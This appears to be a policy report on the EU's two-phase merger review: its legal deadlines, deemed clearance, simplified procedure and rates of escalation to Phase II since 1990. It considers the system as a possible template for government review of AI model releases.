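# Two-phase EU merger review, the share of deals sent to in-depth investigation, and its use as a model for AI releases

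## What EU merger review is and what it could lend to AI

Merger control is the review of company mergers and takeovers by a public authority, usually before the companies complete them. In the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, reviews the largest deals. Companies above a certain size must file a planned deal with the Commission and wait for approval. Most get approval within 25 working days, after a first review called Phase I. The Commission sends about 3% of deals to an in-depth investigation, called Phase II, which lasts 90 to 125 working days. The Council of the European Union set out the rules in *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), known as the Merger Regulation, which replaced a 1989 version.

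The procedure may be useful outside competition law. Governments have begun to ask for access to the most capable AI models before release, and they face the problem of how to check every case without delaying them all, which the Commission has dealt with since 1990.

### Why governments review mergers before they close

Most mergers harm nobody. The Council of the European Union, in which ministers of the member states pass EU laws, started from that view in the Merger Regulation, writing that corporate reorganisations "are to be welcomed" as far as they fit with dynamic competition and can make European industry more competitive. The ministers were worried about "lasting damage to competition". If two of the three firms that make a product merge, customers have fewer suppliers to choose from, and the merged firm may raise its prices or spend less on improving the product. The third firm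 also faces less competition and may do the same.

The Commission first tried something like punishing such harm after it occurred, but found its tools too weak. The 1957 Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community, banned anticompetitive agreements and the abuse of a dominant position, but did not specifically mention mergers. *A Simple Guide to the EC Merger Regulation* (Parisi, 2007) recounts that the Commission's attempts to apply those two bans to mergers exposed their shortcomings, and that by the early 1970s the need for a separate power was plain.

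Late action also has a practical drawback, because merged companies combine their staff, close plants and learn each other's prices and customers. No order can make them forget what they have learned. The Commission can dissolve a prohibited merger that the companies have already carried out. But the Council evidently expected some mergers to be hard to reverse, because it also let the Commission take any other measure that restores the earlier situation "as far as possible" when dissolution cannot restore it.

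The standstill obligation bans companies from completing a deal before the Commission has cleared it. They may sign a contract and plan for after completion, but they must remain separate businesses until then. The Global Legal Post's *Merger Control Law Guide* (2026) lists typical breaches: the buyer votes its new shares, directs the other firm's strategy or starts to integrate the two businesses. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a breach, and the deal's legal validity depends on later clearance. The ban has two exceptions. In a public takeover bid, the buyer may acquire the shares at once if it notifies the Commission without delay and does not vote them, except to protect the value of its investment with the Commission's permission. Companies can also ask for an exemption, and the Commission then weighs the harm that waiting would do to them or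 to others against the threat to competition.

The standstill obligation makes every company that files wait, even if its deal is harmless. Only a few deals warrant a long investigation, so the length of the wait is a large part of the burden the system imposes.

### Which deals, which harm, and who decides

Companies must notify a deal if their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. They must also notify it if it meets a second test, which sets lower amounts but requires sales spread over at least three member states. Neither test applies if each company makes more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state.

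A "deal" here is any lasting change in who controls a business, including some joint ventures and some minority stakes. According to The Global Legal Post, a 23.93% stake has been enough for control in a company whose other shareholders were scattered and rarely came to meetings.

The thresholds are based on the size of the companies, not the danger of the deal. Two large groups that set up a joint venture operating wholly outside Europe must still notify it, and small deals between large groups get no exemption. This test is crude, but a company can work out from its accounts whether it has to file, and the Commission sorts deals by risk afterwards. The Commission also cannot call in a deal below the thresholds, however worrying, unless a national authority or the companies refer it. The EU courts are now considering how far such referrals can go, after the Commission accepted one from Italy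 on the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai, a deal that fell below the Italian thresholds too.

The Commission must prohibit a deal that would cause a "significant impediment to effective competition" and clear any that would not. Officials have to forecast the effects, since the merged company does not exist yet. They look at the companies' market position and financial power, the alternatives open to customers, barriers to new competitors, and trends in supply and demand. A combined market share of 25% or less is an indication that a deal is harmless. Savings and other efficiencies count in a deal's favour if the companies show that they benefit consumers.

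Officials in the Commission's Directorate-General for Competition carry out the investigation. Harder cases need approval at a higher level. In Parisi's account of the practice in 2007, the commissioner for competition could clear a deal alone in Phase I, needed the agreement of the Commission's president to open Phase II, and had to bring the final decision in a Phase II case before all the commissioners together. The EU courts can review decisions from either phase.

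### Two phases, in an invented deal

Suppose a large Dutch paint maker agrees to buy a large Spanish one. The companies talk informally to European Commission officials, then file a notification that describes their products, markets and competitors. Once the notification is complete, the Phase I deadline starts to run, and the officials ask customers and rivals about the deal. If the Dutch firm sells wall paint and the Spanish one car paint, the Commission clears the deal in Phase I and the companies complete it. But suppose both also make a coating for ships' hulls, only one other firm in Europe does, and shipyards complain. The companies can still end the matter in Phase I by offering commitments, such as selling one of the two hull-coating businesses. If they offer nothing adequate and the Commission has "serious doubts" about the deal, it opens Phase II. The officials then have months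 to test whether shipyards could buy elsewhere, and the companies get a hearing and a chance to answer objections in writing. At the end, the Commission clears the deal, clears it with commitments or prohibits it, unless the companies abandon it first. If the Commission misses the deadline in either phase, the law treats the deal as approved.

The EU briefly reviews every notified merger in Phase I and investigates a few in depth in Phase II. The first review therefore has to be good enough to identify those few. In the US, companies file a fairly light form, and the authorities send a "second request" for more information if a deal concerns them. The European Commission considered this method and rejected it. Parisi, citing its own 1990 account, reports that the Commission wanted all the information at the outset, so that it would open Phase II because it had doubts about a deal and never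 merely because it knew too little.

The drawback is a much more burdensome form for everyone. To reduce this burden, the Commission later introduced a simplified procedure, in 2000, for deals that are unlikely to cause trouble, and companies using it now file a short form. For other deals, as Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria (2025) explain in *Merger Control 2025*, the Commission tends to do much of its review in talks before notification, because Phase I has a fixed length however complex the case. These talks have no time limit and can take months, so for a difficult deal the 25 working days of Phase I are only part of the wait.

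### Where the design came from

The Commission proposed a merger regulation in 1973. The member states took sixteen years to agree on one, with Germany and Britain the most reluctant. The plan for a single European market by 1992 finally persuaded them. *Council Regulation (EEC) No 4064/89* (Council of the European Communities, 1989) noted that the removal of internal borders was already leading to major corporate reorganisations and would lead to more. A single review in Brussels would spare companies a string of national ones.

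According to Parisi, the governments were reluctant to hand over this power and doubted that the Commission could act in time. They answered the first concern with high turnover thresholds, which left smaller deals to national authorities, and the second with deadlines that the Commission cannot waive. Parisi was a lawyer at the US Federal Trade Commission writing for American practitioners eighteen years later, so this is a second-hand account of motives. The regulation does not explain the deadlines, but its terms fit Parisi's account well. The Commission had one month for the first phase and four months for the second, and if it had not decided by then, the deal went through.

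The original standstill lasted only three weeks from notification, less than the first phase, and the Commission had to take a separate decision to hold a deal for longer. Under the Merger Regulation of 2004, the hold lasts until clearance. The member states set deadlines for the Commission from the start, but companies were only later required to wait until the review was finished.

The 2004 reform also changed the test of harm. Under the 1989 rules, the Commission could prohibit a deal only if it created or strengthened a dominant position. Ministers came to see a possible gap in this test, because in a market with few sellers a merger can remove an important rival and raise prices even if no single firm dominates. The 2004 wording covers that case. The reform kept the two phases, the binding deadlines and approval by silence. In July 2026 The Global Legal Post expected no amendment to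 the regulation, though the Commission was revising its guidelines on how to assess mergers.

### The question for AI

A government that wants to see AI models before release has to choose how many to hold back, and for how long. If it holds none, it can act only after release, when a model may already be in wide use. If it holds all of them until it has tested them thoroughly, it delays useful products and needs many testers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for this testing. The think tank Third Way argues for mandatory vetting in *Check Before Launch* and puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, too little to assess models systematically.

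The United States has tried intervening after release. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes a 2026 export control order that shut down the AI company Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days. A government can therefore withdraw a model that runs on its developer's own computers, much as the Commission can dissolve a merger. But the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, pointed out that the resulting uncertainty can disrupt businesses around the world that rely on the models. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, a government has no real way to withdraw the model because anyone may have a copy.

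American officials have also asked for access to models up to thirty days before release. Tech Policy Press objects that this arrangement has had no published criteria, defined timelines or legal basis. EU merger review has all three, which is the main reason to look at it. Congress may yet supply a legal basis, since senators have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

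People who write about AI regulation have borrowed from many fields. Third Way compares AI models with cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Anthropic has proposed a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) takes its "two-layer" warning system from bank supervision, and *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* suggests an industry-funded body under a public agency, as in finance. Two other proposals are closer to merger control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would require developers to notify the government before large training runs, but not before releases. War on the Rocks, a defence policy outlet, published a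 plan for a review body and a narrow power to restrict models, with written decisions, strict time limits and court review.

None of these is the EU's procedure. Tech Policy Press' *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* discusses merger law and AI, but it is about investments such as Microsoft's in OpenAI and whether competition authorities can reach them. Searches found no proposal to use the EU's two phases for AI releases, and the comparison is this report's own. The problem it addresses is familiar, though. *Certified Safe* (2024), which describes a scheme under which developers would need a regulator's approval, lists among its open difficulties how to minimise scrutiny while still assuring safety.

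The Cato Institute considers pre-approval of the kind used for medicines a poor fit for a technology that moves as fast as AI. EU merger review is also a form of pre-approval, so it could work as a model for AI only if the first phase is short and clears most cases. Cato also notes that the AI industry has no clear public standard for what makes a model dangerous, which seems the harder problem. The Commission looks for one defined kind of harm and can draw on decades of cases. Without such a standard, an AI reviewer working to a deadline would have little basis for its doubts.

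The next sections each take one kind of evidence on how well the EU system sorts its cases: the text of the law, the Commission's own counts, economic theory, statistical studies, individual deals and measured durations. The report then covers governments' record with AI models and works through a two-phase review of AI releases in detail.

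## What the law sets: deadlines, the test for escalation, and silence as clearance

Three articles of the Merger Regulation set out most of the procedure. Article 6 covers Phase I, Article 8 covers the decisions that end Phase II, and Article 10 sets the deadlines for both. The deadlines are in working days, which exclude weekends and the Commission's own holidays, so 25 working days are about five weeks.

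### How Phase I runs and ends

The Commission has at most 25 working days to decide, counted from the working day after it receives a notification. If information is missing, the count starts on the working day after the Commission receives the rest.

The Phase I limit rises to 35 working days if the companies offer commitments or a member state asks to take the case. The companies have 20 working days to offer commitments. A member state has 15 working days from receiving its copy of the notification to make its request, on the ground that the deal affects competition in a distinct market on its territory. If both happen, the limit is still 35.

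The Commission ends most Phase I reviews by clearing the deal. It can also find that the deal falls outside the regulation, pass all or part of the case to a national authority, clear the deal with commitments, or open Phase II. The companies can also withdraw.

The Council wanted the Commission to accept commitments in Phase I only where the competition problem is "readily identifiable and can easily be remedied". In the invented paint merger, selling one complete hull-coating business would probably qualify. A promise to supply a rival with resin at fair prices for ten years would be much harder to judge in the ten extra days. The Commission can attach conditions and obligations to such a clearance. If a company breaks a condition, such as the sale itself, the deal is treated as if the Commission had never approved it. If it breaks an obligation, typically a step needed to carry out the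 sale, the Commission may revoke its decision.

The Commission can also revoke a clearance if it rests on incorrect information for which one of the companies is responsible, or if a company obtained it by deceit. It can then decide again with no deadline. But if officials had accurate information and their forecast was wrong, the regulation gives the Commission no power to reopen the case, and the mistaken clearance stands. The first review therefore matters more than it would if the regulator could look again a year later.

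### Serious doubts, and the higher bar for a prohibition

The Commission opens Phase II if a deal "raises serious doubts" about its compatibility with the common market. The Council did not define the phrase, and officials have room for judgement in applying it. But if they find serious doubts, the Commission must open Phase II, as *EU Merger control Overview* explains, and if they find none, it must clear the deal. It therefore cannot send a random sample of harmless-looking deals to Phase II, even though that would be a useful test of how well its first review works.

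To prohibit a deal, the Commission must go beyond doubts and conclude that the deal would significantly impede effective competition. In July 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled a dispute over how sure the Commission must be, in *Commission v CK Telecoms*. In 2016, the Commission had prohibited the owner of the British mobile operator Three from buying its rival O2, which would have left Britain with three mobile networks instead of four. The General Court, the lower EU court, annulled the prohibition in 2020, holding that the Commission had to show a "strong probability" of harm. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back. It ruled that the Commission has to show only that harm is more likely than not, and that the same standard applies when it clears a deal. The regulation contains no presumption for or against a deal.

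Suppose officials put the chance of harm from a deal at 30% after Phase I. The law sets no number for serious doubts, but 30% could well be enough to open Phase II. If the estimate were still 30% at the end of Phase II, the Commission would have to clear the deal. Under the law, then, we should expect clearances after Phase II, and a clearance does not prove that officials were wrong to investigate. If the deal was harmless, the escalation was needless, but officials could not have known that before they investigated.

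The CK Telecoms ruling matters for the same reason. Under the General Court's standard, the Commission could have investigated a deal for months, found that it would more likely than not cause harm, and still had to clear it because the probability was not high enough. Phase II would therefore have caught fewer of the harmful deals that reached it.

### How Phase II runs and ends

In Phase II the Commission collects far more evidence. According to *EU Merger control Overview*, officials gather the companies' internal documents and extensive economic data, send more detailed questionnaires to other firms in the market, and conduct site visits. They also examine any efficiencies the companies claim.

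Under Article 8, the Commission's final decision can be to clear the deal, clear it with commitments, or prohibit it. The companies can also abandon the deal, but they must satisfy the Commission that they have done so. The Commission must clear a deal as soon as its serious doubts are resolved, rather than wait for the deadline.

The basic period is 90 working days from the opening of Phase II. If companies offer commitments on or after day 55, the period is extended by 15 working days, because the Commission needs time to consult customers, rivals and member states about the offer. The Commission later closed a gap in this rule, so the extension also applies when companies make an offer before day 55 and revise it on or after that day.

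The companies may request a further extension once, within 15 working days of the opening. After that, the Commission can propose an extension at any time, but the companies must agree. Together, these extensions may not exceed 20 working days.

| Phase | Limit in working days | What triggers it | Latest moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 25 | Complete notification | |
| Phase I, extended | 35 in total | Companies offer commitments | Day 20 of Phase I |
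| Phase I, extended | 35 in total | Member state asks for the case | 15 working days after it receives its copy |
| Phase II | 90 | Decision to open Phase II | |
| Phase II, late commitments | 105 in total | Companies offer or revise commitments on or after day 55 | Normally day 65 of Phase II |
| Phase II, further extension | Up to 20 more, so 125 at most | Companies ask | Day 15 of Phase II, one request only |
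| Phase II, further extension | Within the same 20 | Commission proposes and companies agree | Any time during Phase II |

The Commission cannot lengthen either phase on its own. It can do so only if the companies offer remedies or agree to an extension or, in Phase I, if a member state makes a request. It can stop the clock only if a company's conduct has forced it to demand information by formal decision or order an inspection. Companies often agree to more time because the Commission might otherwise prohibit the deal before they can persuade it to approve.

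### One deal on the calendar

Suppose the two paint makers complete their notification on Friday 29 January 2027. Leaving holidays aside, Phase I starts on Monday 1 February. If their products do not compete, the Commission must decide by Friday 5 March, five weeks after the notification. It may decide sooner, but it usually waits until the member states' 15 working days are over, around 19 February.

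Now suppose both firms make hull coatings and shipyards complain. On Friday 26 February, day 20, the companies offer to sell a small coating brand, which moves the end of Phase I to Friday 19 March. The Commission finds the offer too weak and opens Phase II on that day. Phase II's 90 working days would end on Friday 23 July. By Friday 9 April, the companies ask for 20 more working days, which moves the deadline to 20 August. On Friday 18 June, day 65, they offer to sell the whole Spanish hull-coating business, which moves the deadline another 15 working days, to Friday 10 September.

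This longest path takes 35 + 125 = 160 working days, or 32 weeks, compared with five weeks for the simple case. If the Commission opens Phase II after 25 working days and no deadline is extended, the limit is 25 + 90 = 115 working days, or 23 weeks. Holidays push all these dates back somewhat, and talks before notification and suspended deadlines can add much more time.

A company that signs a deal can therefore work out the latest decision date under each path, not counting pre-notification talks or any suspension of the deadline. It can write that date into the contract and arrange its financing to match.

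### Silence as clearance

Under Article 10(6), a deal is cleared if the Commission misses a deadline, including the deadline for opening Phase II. This applies even if officials have serious doubts on the last day of Phase I but fail to get the decision adopted. Any commitments the companies offered are not binding, because the Commission makes commitments binding by attaching them to a decision. It is also unclear whether the Commission can revoke such a clearance, because the Council gave it power to revoke decisions that it "took" and did not mention deemed clearances.

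The Council also gave silence a legal effect when the Commission and the member states decide who reviews a deal, so inaction cannot block a case at this stage. Before notifying a deal, companies may suggest that a national authority handle it. If the member state does not answer within 15 working days, the law treats it as having agreed. If the Commission then fails to decide within its own 25 working days, the case goes to that member state.

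Deemed clearance gives the regulator a strong reason to assign staff early, drop minor questions and reach a decision, because it loses its power over the deal if it is late. If silence meant refusal, delay would hurt the companies but not the regulator, and officials could block a deal without ever giving reasons that a court could review. This is an inference from the rule, as the regulation does not discuss the regulator's incentives.

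Deemed clearance may also lead to more needless escalations than flexible deadlines would. An official who still has open questions on day 24 can either clear the deal for good or recommend Phase II, which adds at least 90 working days. The official has a personal incentive to recommend Phase II, because clearing a deal that turns out to be harmful will look like a blunder, while the burden of a needless escalation falls mostly on the companies. The serious-doubts test limits this incentive, but only loosely, because nobody has defined it precisely.

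Officials also have reason to gather as much information as possible before the review period starts, by talking to the companies at length or by declaring a notification incomplete.

Because a merger is deemed cleared if the Commission misses its deadline, companies could otherwise gain by answering slowly. The Council therefore provided that the deadline period starts only when the information is complete, and it lets the Commission suspend the period when a company fails to provide required information.

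The deadline also does not depend on the Commission's workload. If twice as many companies file in one month, each case still has 25 working days. The Commission can accept this because most deals are plainly harmless and a deemed clearance would usually do no damage. A government that adopted the same rule for AI models would have to let them be released unexamined whenever government testers fell behind. That may be tolerable for a modest update to a known system, but much less so for a frontier model with new abilities.

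### What the 2004 reform changed

The 1989 regulation allowed one month for Phase I, or six weeks if a member state asked for the case. A 1997 amendment also allowed six weeks if the companies offered commitments. Phase II had a four-month limit that could not be extended, even if the companies offered commitments or agreed to more time.

The 2004 reform set the deadlines in working days instead of months but barely changed the basic periods. One month, or about 22 working days, became 25, and four months, or about 87, became 90. The main change was extra time for hard cases, which raised the longest possible review from roughly 117 working days to 160, not counting time when the clock was stopped.

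The Council gave two reasons. The Commission needed time to analyse commitments, test them with other firms in the market and consult member states. It also needed time to investigate and to verify the facts and arguments that companies submitted. Three court defeats in 2002 probably strengthened the second reason. EU judges annulled the Commission's prohibitions of Airtours' purchase of First Choice, Schneider's of Legrand and Tetra Laval's of Sidel before the European Commission (2003) put its proposal to the Council. The judges found serious faults in the Commission's evidence and reasoning, and building a case that meets their standard takes longer.

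Most of the new time depends on the companies, which choose whether to offer commitments late and must request or accept the 20 working days. The Council thus gave the Commission more time for difficult deals without letting it delay a deal by itself. This was a sensible answer to governments that had doubted the Commission's speed since the 1980s.

The reform also changed when the clock starts. Under the 1989 rules, companies had to notify within a week of signing their agreement. They may now file at any time before completing the deal, or even before signing if they can show a good-faith intention to conclude an agreement. This gives companies time to prepare a complete notification, and lets the Commission ask for further preparation before it accepts the case.

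### The simplified procedure

Long before Phase II becomes a possibility, some deals qualify for the simplified procedure, mostly on the basis of market share. The Commission ends these cases with a short decision, but the ordinary time limit still applies, which is 25 working days from notification according to the notice reproduced in Europalov's *Retningslinjer om forenklet prosedyre for fusjonskontroll*.

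A deal qualifies for the simplified procedure if the companies neither compete nor supply each other's markets. A joint venture with little or no business in Europe also qualifies, as does a change from joint to sole control of a company. Competitors qualify if their combined market share is below 20%. A supplier and a customer generally qualify if each has a market share below 30%. The Commission set these limits at 15% and 25% in 2000 and raised them in 2013.

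In 2013 it also admitted competitors with larger shares if the merger adds little to concentration. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. If firms with shares of *a* and *b* per cent merge, the index rises by

(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*.

This increase, called the delta, must be below 150, and the combined share must be below 50%. A firm with 40% of a market can buy one with 1.5% under the simplified procedure, because the delta is 2 × 40 × 1.5 = 120. If the smaller firm has 2%, the delta is 160 and the deal needs a normal review.

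The Commission widened the procedure again from September 2023 to reduce the administrative burden (European Commission, *Merger Simplification Package*, 2023). The European Commission's *Mergers* describes two new categories, both for deals between suppliers and customers. One covers companies that have less than 30% of the supplier's market and make less than 30% of the purchases in it. The other allows shares up to 50% if the delta is below 150 and the same company has the smaller share in both markets. The companies must meet these limits under every plausible definition of the market, so they cannot qualify by choosing a favourable one.

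The 2023 notice also contains a "flexibility clause", which lets the Commission simplify its review of deals that narrowly miss the ordinary limits. The clause covers competitors with a combined share of 20 to 25%. For suppliers and customers, White & Case's *European Commission trims merger procedures, leaving scope for a further trim* gives a range of 30 to 35%, or up to 50% in one market if the share in the other is no more than 10%. Joint ventures can qualify with European turnover and assets below €150 million. If a deal affects several markets, companies can combine the ordinary categories with any part of the clause except the one for joint ventures, and the whole deal then gets simplified treatment, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *EU Commission Adopts New Merger Simplification Package* (2023).

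Market shares are a crude measure of how much a merger could harm competition. A firm with 3% of sales may be about to launch a product that would threaten the market leader's position, yet its purchase would pass most share tests. The Commission therefore keeps the right to give any qualifying deal a normal review. Its notice gives a non-exhaustive list of circumstances that may justify one, including markets that are hard to define, a recent entrant or important innovator among the merging firms, and stakes in competing companies. Concerns raised by a member state or another company may also justify a normal review if the Commission finds them substantiated.

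The Commission then tells the companies that the simplified procedure is unsuitable and may require the full notification. If it does, the review period starts only when that notification is complete, so companies that file the short form for an unsuitable deal can lose several weeks. The Commission can still open Phase II in such a case if the normal review leaves it with serious doubts, because the simplified procedure affects only how much evidence officials see at the start.

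For anyone who wants to copy the system, this stage may be as instructive as Phase II. The Commission can lighten most reviews because market share is easy to calculate and predicts harm fairly well, and it keeps the discretion to depart from that measure when it is misleading. A regulator of AI models would need a similar measure and similar discretion, and it is not obvious what the measure would be.

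### The merger guidelines of December 2026

The Commission adopted new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026. They apply to deals notified after 1 January 2027, according to Sky TG24's *Ue, adottate le linee guida su fusioni e acquisizioni* (2026), so they would cover the invented paint merger. They replace the 2004 and 2008 guidelines, which explained how the Commission judges a merger's effects. Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026) reported that Germany and France had pushed for changes.

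The regulation sets the deadlines, the serious-doubts test and deemed clearance, and the guidelines do not change them. "We don't change the regulation, but we evolve in the way we read it," the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said in April, as quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission to submit revised merger control guidelines for consultation* (2026). The guidelines do bind the Commission to some degree. Baker McKenzie's *The Commission's proposed merger guidelines* (2026) notes that the Commission has to justify any departure from them.

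The main change is that the Commission will give more weight to mergers' long-term gains in innovation, investment, resilience and sustainability, while keeping its power to block harmful deals, according to B.T.'s *EU åbner for større virksomhedsfusioner for at konkurrere globalt* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, küresel rekabette daha güçlü şirketler için birleşme kriterlerini yeniledi* adds that companies will have to support the claimed gains with concrete data.

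This could change the outcomes of Phase II more than it changes which deals go there. A claim that a merger will speed up investment over ten years is difficult to check in 25 working days, so if two large competitors propose to merge and promise such gains, officials may well still have serious doubts at the end of Phase I. They would then examine the gains in Phase II and clear some deals they would once have prohibited.

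The guidelines could affect the sorting of deals more directly through their indicators that a merger is harmless. In the draft of April 2026, a combined share below 25% was one such indicator for mergers between competitors, according to White & Case's *The European Commission’s new draft Merger Guidelines*. The regulation already uses the same figure. The draft also removed a separate 30% threshold for mergers between firms that do not compete, according to Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines*. This change was stricter than the old guidelines, although the draft was generally more lenient. A separate notice from 2023 sets the limits for the simplified procedure.

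The new "innovation shield" is meant to reassure companies that buy small innovative firms or research projects. Sky TG24 lists it among the main features of the adopted guidelines. The draft guidelines described five situations in which such a purchase is unlikely to raise concerns. McDermott's *A new era for EU merger control* sets out one of them, in which one company's research project overlaps with the other's existing business, the merged company has no more than 40% of the market, and at least three competitors have independent research projects.

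Few start-ups will need this shield, however, because even the lower notification thresholds require at least two companies with more than €100 million of EU turnover each, and most start-ups sell far less. The shield should matter mainly for deals that national authorities refer to the Commission and for research projects inside larger companies, and it may keep a few of those out of Phase II.

Companies that hope for larger mergers are waiting to see how the Commission applies the new merger guidelines. The telecoms lobby group Connect Europe welcomed them, but wrote in *New EU Merger Guidelines must turn Europe’s competitiveness ambitions into economic reality* (2026) that "the real test starts now" and asked for a tangible shift in decisions. The first deals under the guidelines will reach the Commission in January 2027. Any effect on the share of deals sent to Phase II will take much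 longer to show, because that share is small and varies from year to year.

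## How many deals are escalated: the Commission's figures since 1990

The European Commission publishes a table of its merger cases since 21 September 1990, when the first merger regulation took effect. By 31 May 2025, companies had notified 9,647 deals, and the Commission had opened Phase II for 304 of them, or 3.2%. Practitioners tend to quote this long-run figure. Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*, put it at 3% and add that companies withdrew another 2% of deals before Phase II began.

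The current rate is much lower. In 1999 the Commission opened Phase II for 20 of 276 deals, or 7.2%. The rate last exceeded 3% in 2015, and from 2023 to 2025 it was 1.1%. Nearly two-thirds of the 304 Phase II cases date from before 2010, so a government that expects a two-phase system to escalate "about 3%" of cases is relying mostly on old data.

### What became of 9,647 notifications

| Result of Phase I, 1990 to May 2025 | Deals | Share of notifications |
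|---|---|---|
| Cleared unconditionally | 8,650 | 89.7% |
| (of these, under the simplified procedure) | 5,325 | 55.2% |
| Cleared with commitments | 361 | 3.7% |
| Sent to Phase II | 304 | 3.2% |
| Withdrawn by the companies | 201 | 2.1% |
| Outside the regulation | 56 | 0.6% |
| Passed in full to a national authority | 53 | 0.5% |

These results account for all but 22 of the notifications. Companies were filing about 32 deals a month in early 2025, so one would expect roughly that many to be still under review at the end of May. The table has no line for deals that are deemed cleared when the Commission misses a deadline, but these figures suggest that this happens very rarely, if at all.

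Almost every company also waits for the Commission's decision before completing its deal. Since 1990 the Commission has granted 140 exemptions from the standstill obligation, about one for every 70 notifications, and only one in 2024.

The table covers only deals that companies notified to the Commission. Before notification, the Commission agreed to hand 214 deals in full to member states, and some of those may have had an in-depth national investigation. It also took on 445 deals that would otherwise have gone to national authorities. Because of these transfers, the decimal places in the escalation rate slightly overstate its precision.

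### The rate over time

| Period | Notified | Sent to Phase II | Share of all notified | Simplified share | Phase II share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 1,197 | 75 | 6.3% | none | 6.3% |
| 2000–2009 | 3,083 | 116 | 3.8% | 48% | 7.3% |
| 2010–2019 | 3,321 | 82 | 2.5% | 67% | 7.4% |
| 2020–2024 | 1,885 | 31 | 1.6% | 80% | 8.1% |
| 2025 | 384 | 4 | 1.0% | 85% | 6.8% |

The rate stayed high until 2001, when the Commission escalated 21 of 335 deals (6.3%). In 2002 it escalated 7 of 277 (2.5%). Since then the rate has fluctuated but generally fallen, to 5 of 356 in 2023 (1.4%) and 3 of 392 in 2024 (0.8%).

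The figures for all of 2025 come from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026). The four Phase II cases concerned branded food (Mars and Kellanova), recorded music (Universal Music Group and Downtown), low-carbon ferronickel (MMG and Anglo American's nickel business) and container terminals (TIL, Hutchison Ports and the terminal company TERCAT). The Commission opened all four after May, so the statistics table alone shows no escalations in 2025.

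By early December 2026, the Commission had opened three more in-depth investigations that year. It opened none in the first quarter, according to *DAMITT Q1 2026* (2026), the law firm Dechert's tracker of major merger investigations. On 28 April it opened one into a paper joint venture between UPM and Sappi (The Brussels Times, *EU challenges paper deal over fears of market dominance and reduced quality*, 2026). In July it opened another into the merger of the offshore engineering firms Saipem and Subsea7 (Mishra, *EC launches detailed investigation into Saipem Subsea 7 merger*, 2026). In October it opened the third, into the Austrian furniture retailer XXXLutz's purchase of its German rival Porta (The Brussels Times, *EU investigates furniture industry merger in Central Europe*, 2026).

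The Commission published its 2025 count of notifications in May 2026, so the 2026 count is probably some months away. If companies filed at the same pace as in 2025, they had notified about 355 deals by early December, and the escalation rate for the year so far is about 0.8%.

With so few cases, a single year's rate means little. If every deal had a 1.6% chance of going to Phase II, the average for 2020 to 2024, the Commission would typically open about six cases in a year with 380 deals, but three or nine would not be unusual. The difference between 2.2% in 2022 and 0.8% in 2024 could easily be due to chance.

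The decline over decades is much harder to attribute to chance. If the underlying rate had been the same in the 2000s and the 2010s, a gap as large as the one between 3.8% and 2.5% would arise about three times in a thousand. If the rate had likewise stayed the same after the 2010s, a fall as large as the one to 1.5% for 2020 to 2025 would arise about once in sixty. These rough calculations treat deals as independent, which is not quite true because mergers in one industry often come in waves.

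### Other ways to count

Most deals in the simplified procedure were never likely to reach Phase II, so leaving them out gives a better idea of the risk for a deal under normal review. From 2000, when the procedure began, to May 2025, the Commission escalated 229 of 8,450 notified deals, or 2.7%. It cleared 5,325 of the 8,450 under the simplified procedure. Among the other 3,125, the escalation rate was 7.3%, or about one in fourteen. Cornerstone Research's *Trends in Merger Investigations and Enforcement at the European Commission*, which covers 2010 to 2019, also measures Phase II as a share of non-simplified deals.

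The companies in the invented paint merger would want this second figure. They know that they both make hull coatings and have a large combined market share, so the hundreds of deals between firms that do not compete are irrelevant to their own chances of an in-depth investigation.

The Commission also had serious doubts about the 361 deals it cleared with commitments in Phase I, which outnumber the in-depth (Phase II) investigations. Together, the two groups make up 665 deals, or 6.9% of all notifications since 1990. Among non-simplified deals since 2000, they account for 548 of 3,125, or more than one in six.

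If we add the 201 withdrawals in Phase I, the total is 866 deals, or 9.0% of notifications. This last step is the weakest, because companies withdraw for many reasons, such as lost financing, a better offer from a rival, or an objection from another regulator. Some companies also withdraw a notification and file it again later, so the same deal appears twice among the notifications.

It is hard to tell from the counts why companies abandon deals, as the Italian bank UniCredit's failed bid for Banco BPM illustrates. The Commission cleared the purchase in June 2025 on condition that UniCredit sell 209 branches. UniCredit then dropped the bid because it could not comply with separate conditions from the Italian government (European Commission, *Report on Competition Policy 2025*, 2026). In the merger statistics, this is a clearance with commitments. If UniCredit had dropped the bid for the same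 reason a few weeks earlier, it would have been a withdrawal, and it might have looked as though the Commission had deterred the deal.

The denominator also depends on who has to file. The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) does not require companies to notify it of mergers, and it looks for deals itself. In 2025 it considered 881 mergers formally or informally, investigated 39 in phase 1 and took 4 to phase 2, according to its *Annual merger investigation outcomes* (2026). It escalated 0.5% of the deals it considered, or 10% of those it formally investigated.

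The escalation rate for AI models would also depend on which releases had to be notified. A government that asked for notice of every minor update would have a far lower rate than one that asked only about frontier models, even if both carried out the same in-depth reviews. The number of in-depth cases is therefore more useful than the rate for deciding how many staff are needed. The Commission opened about twelve in-depth investigations a year in the 2000s, eight in the 2010s and six from 2020 to 2024.

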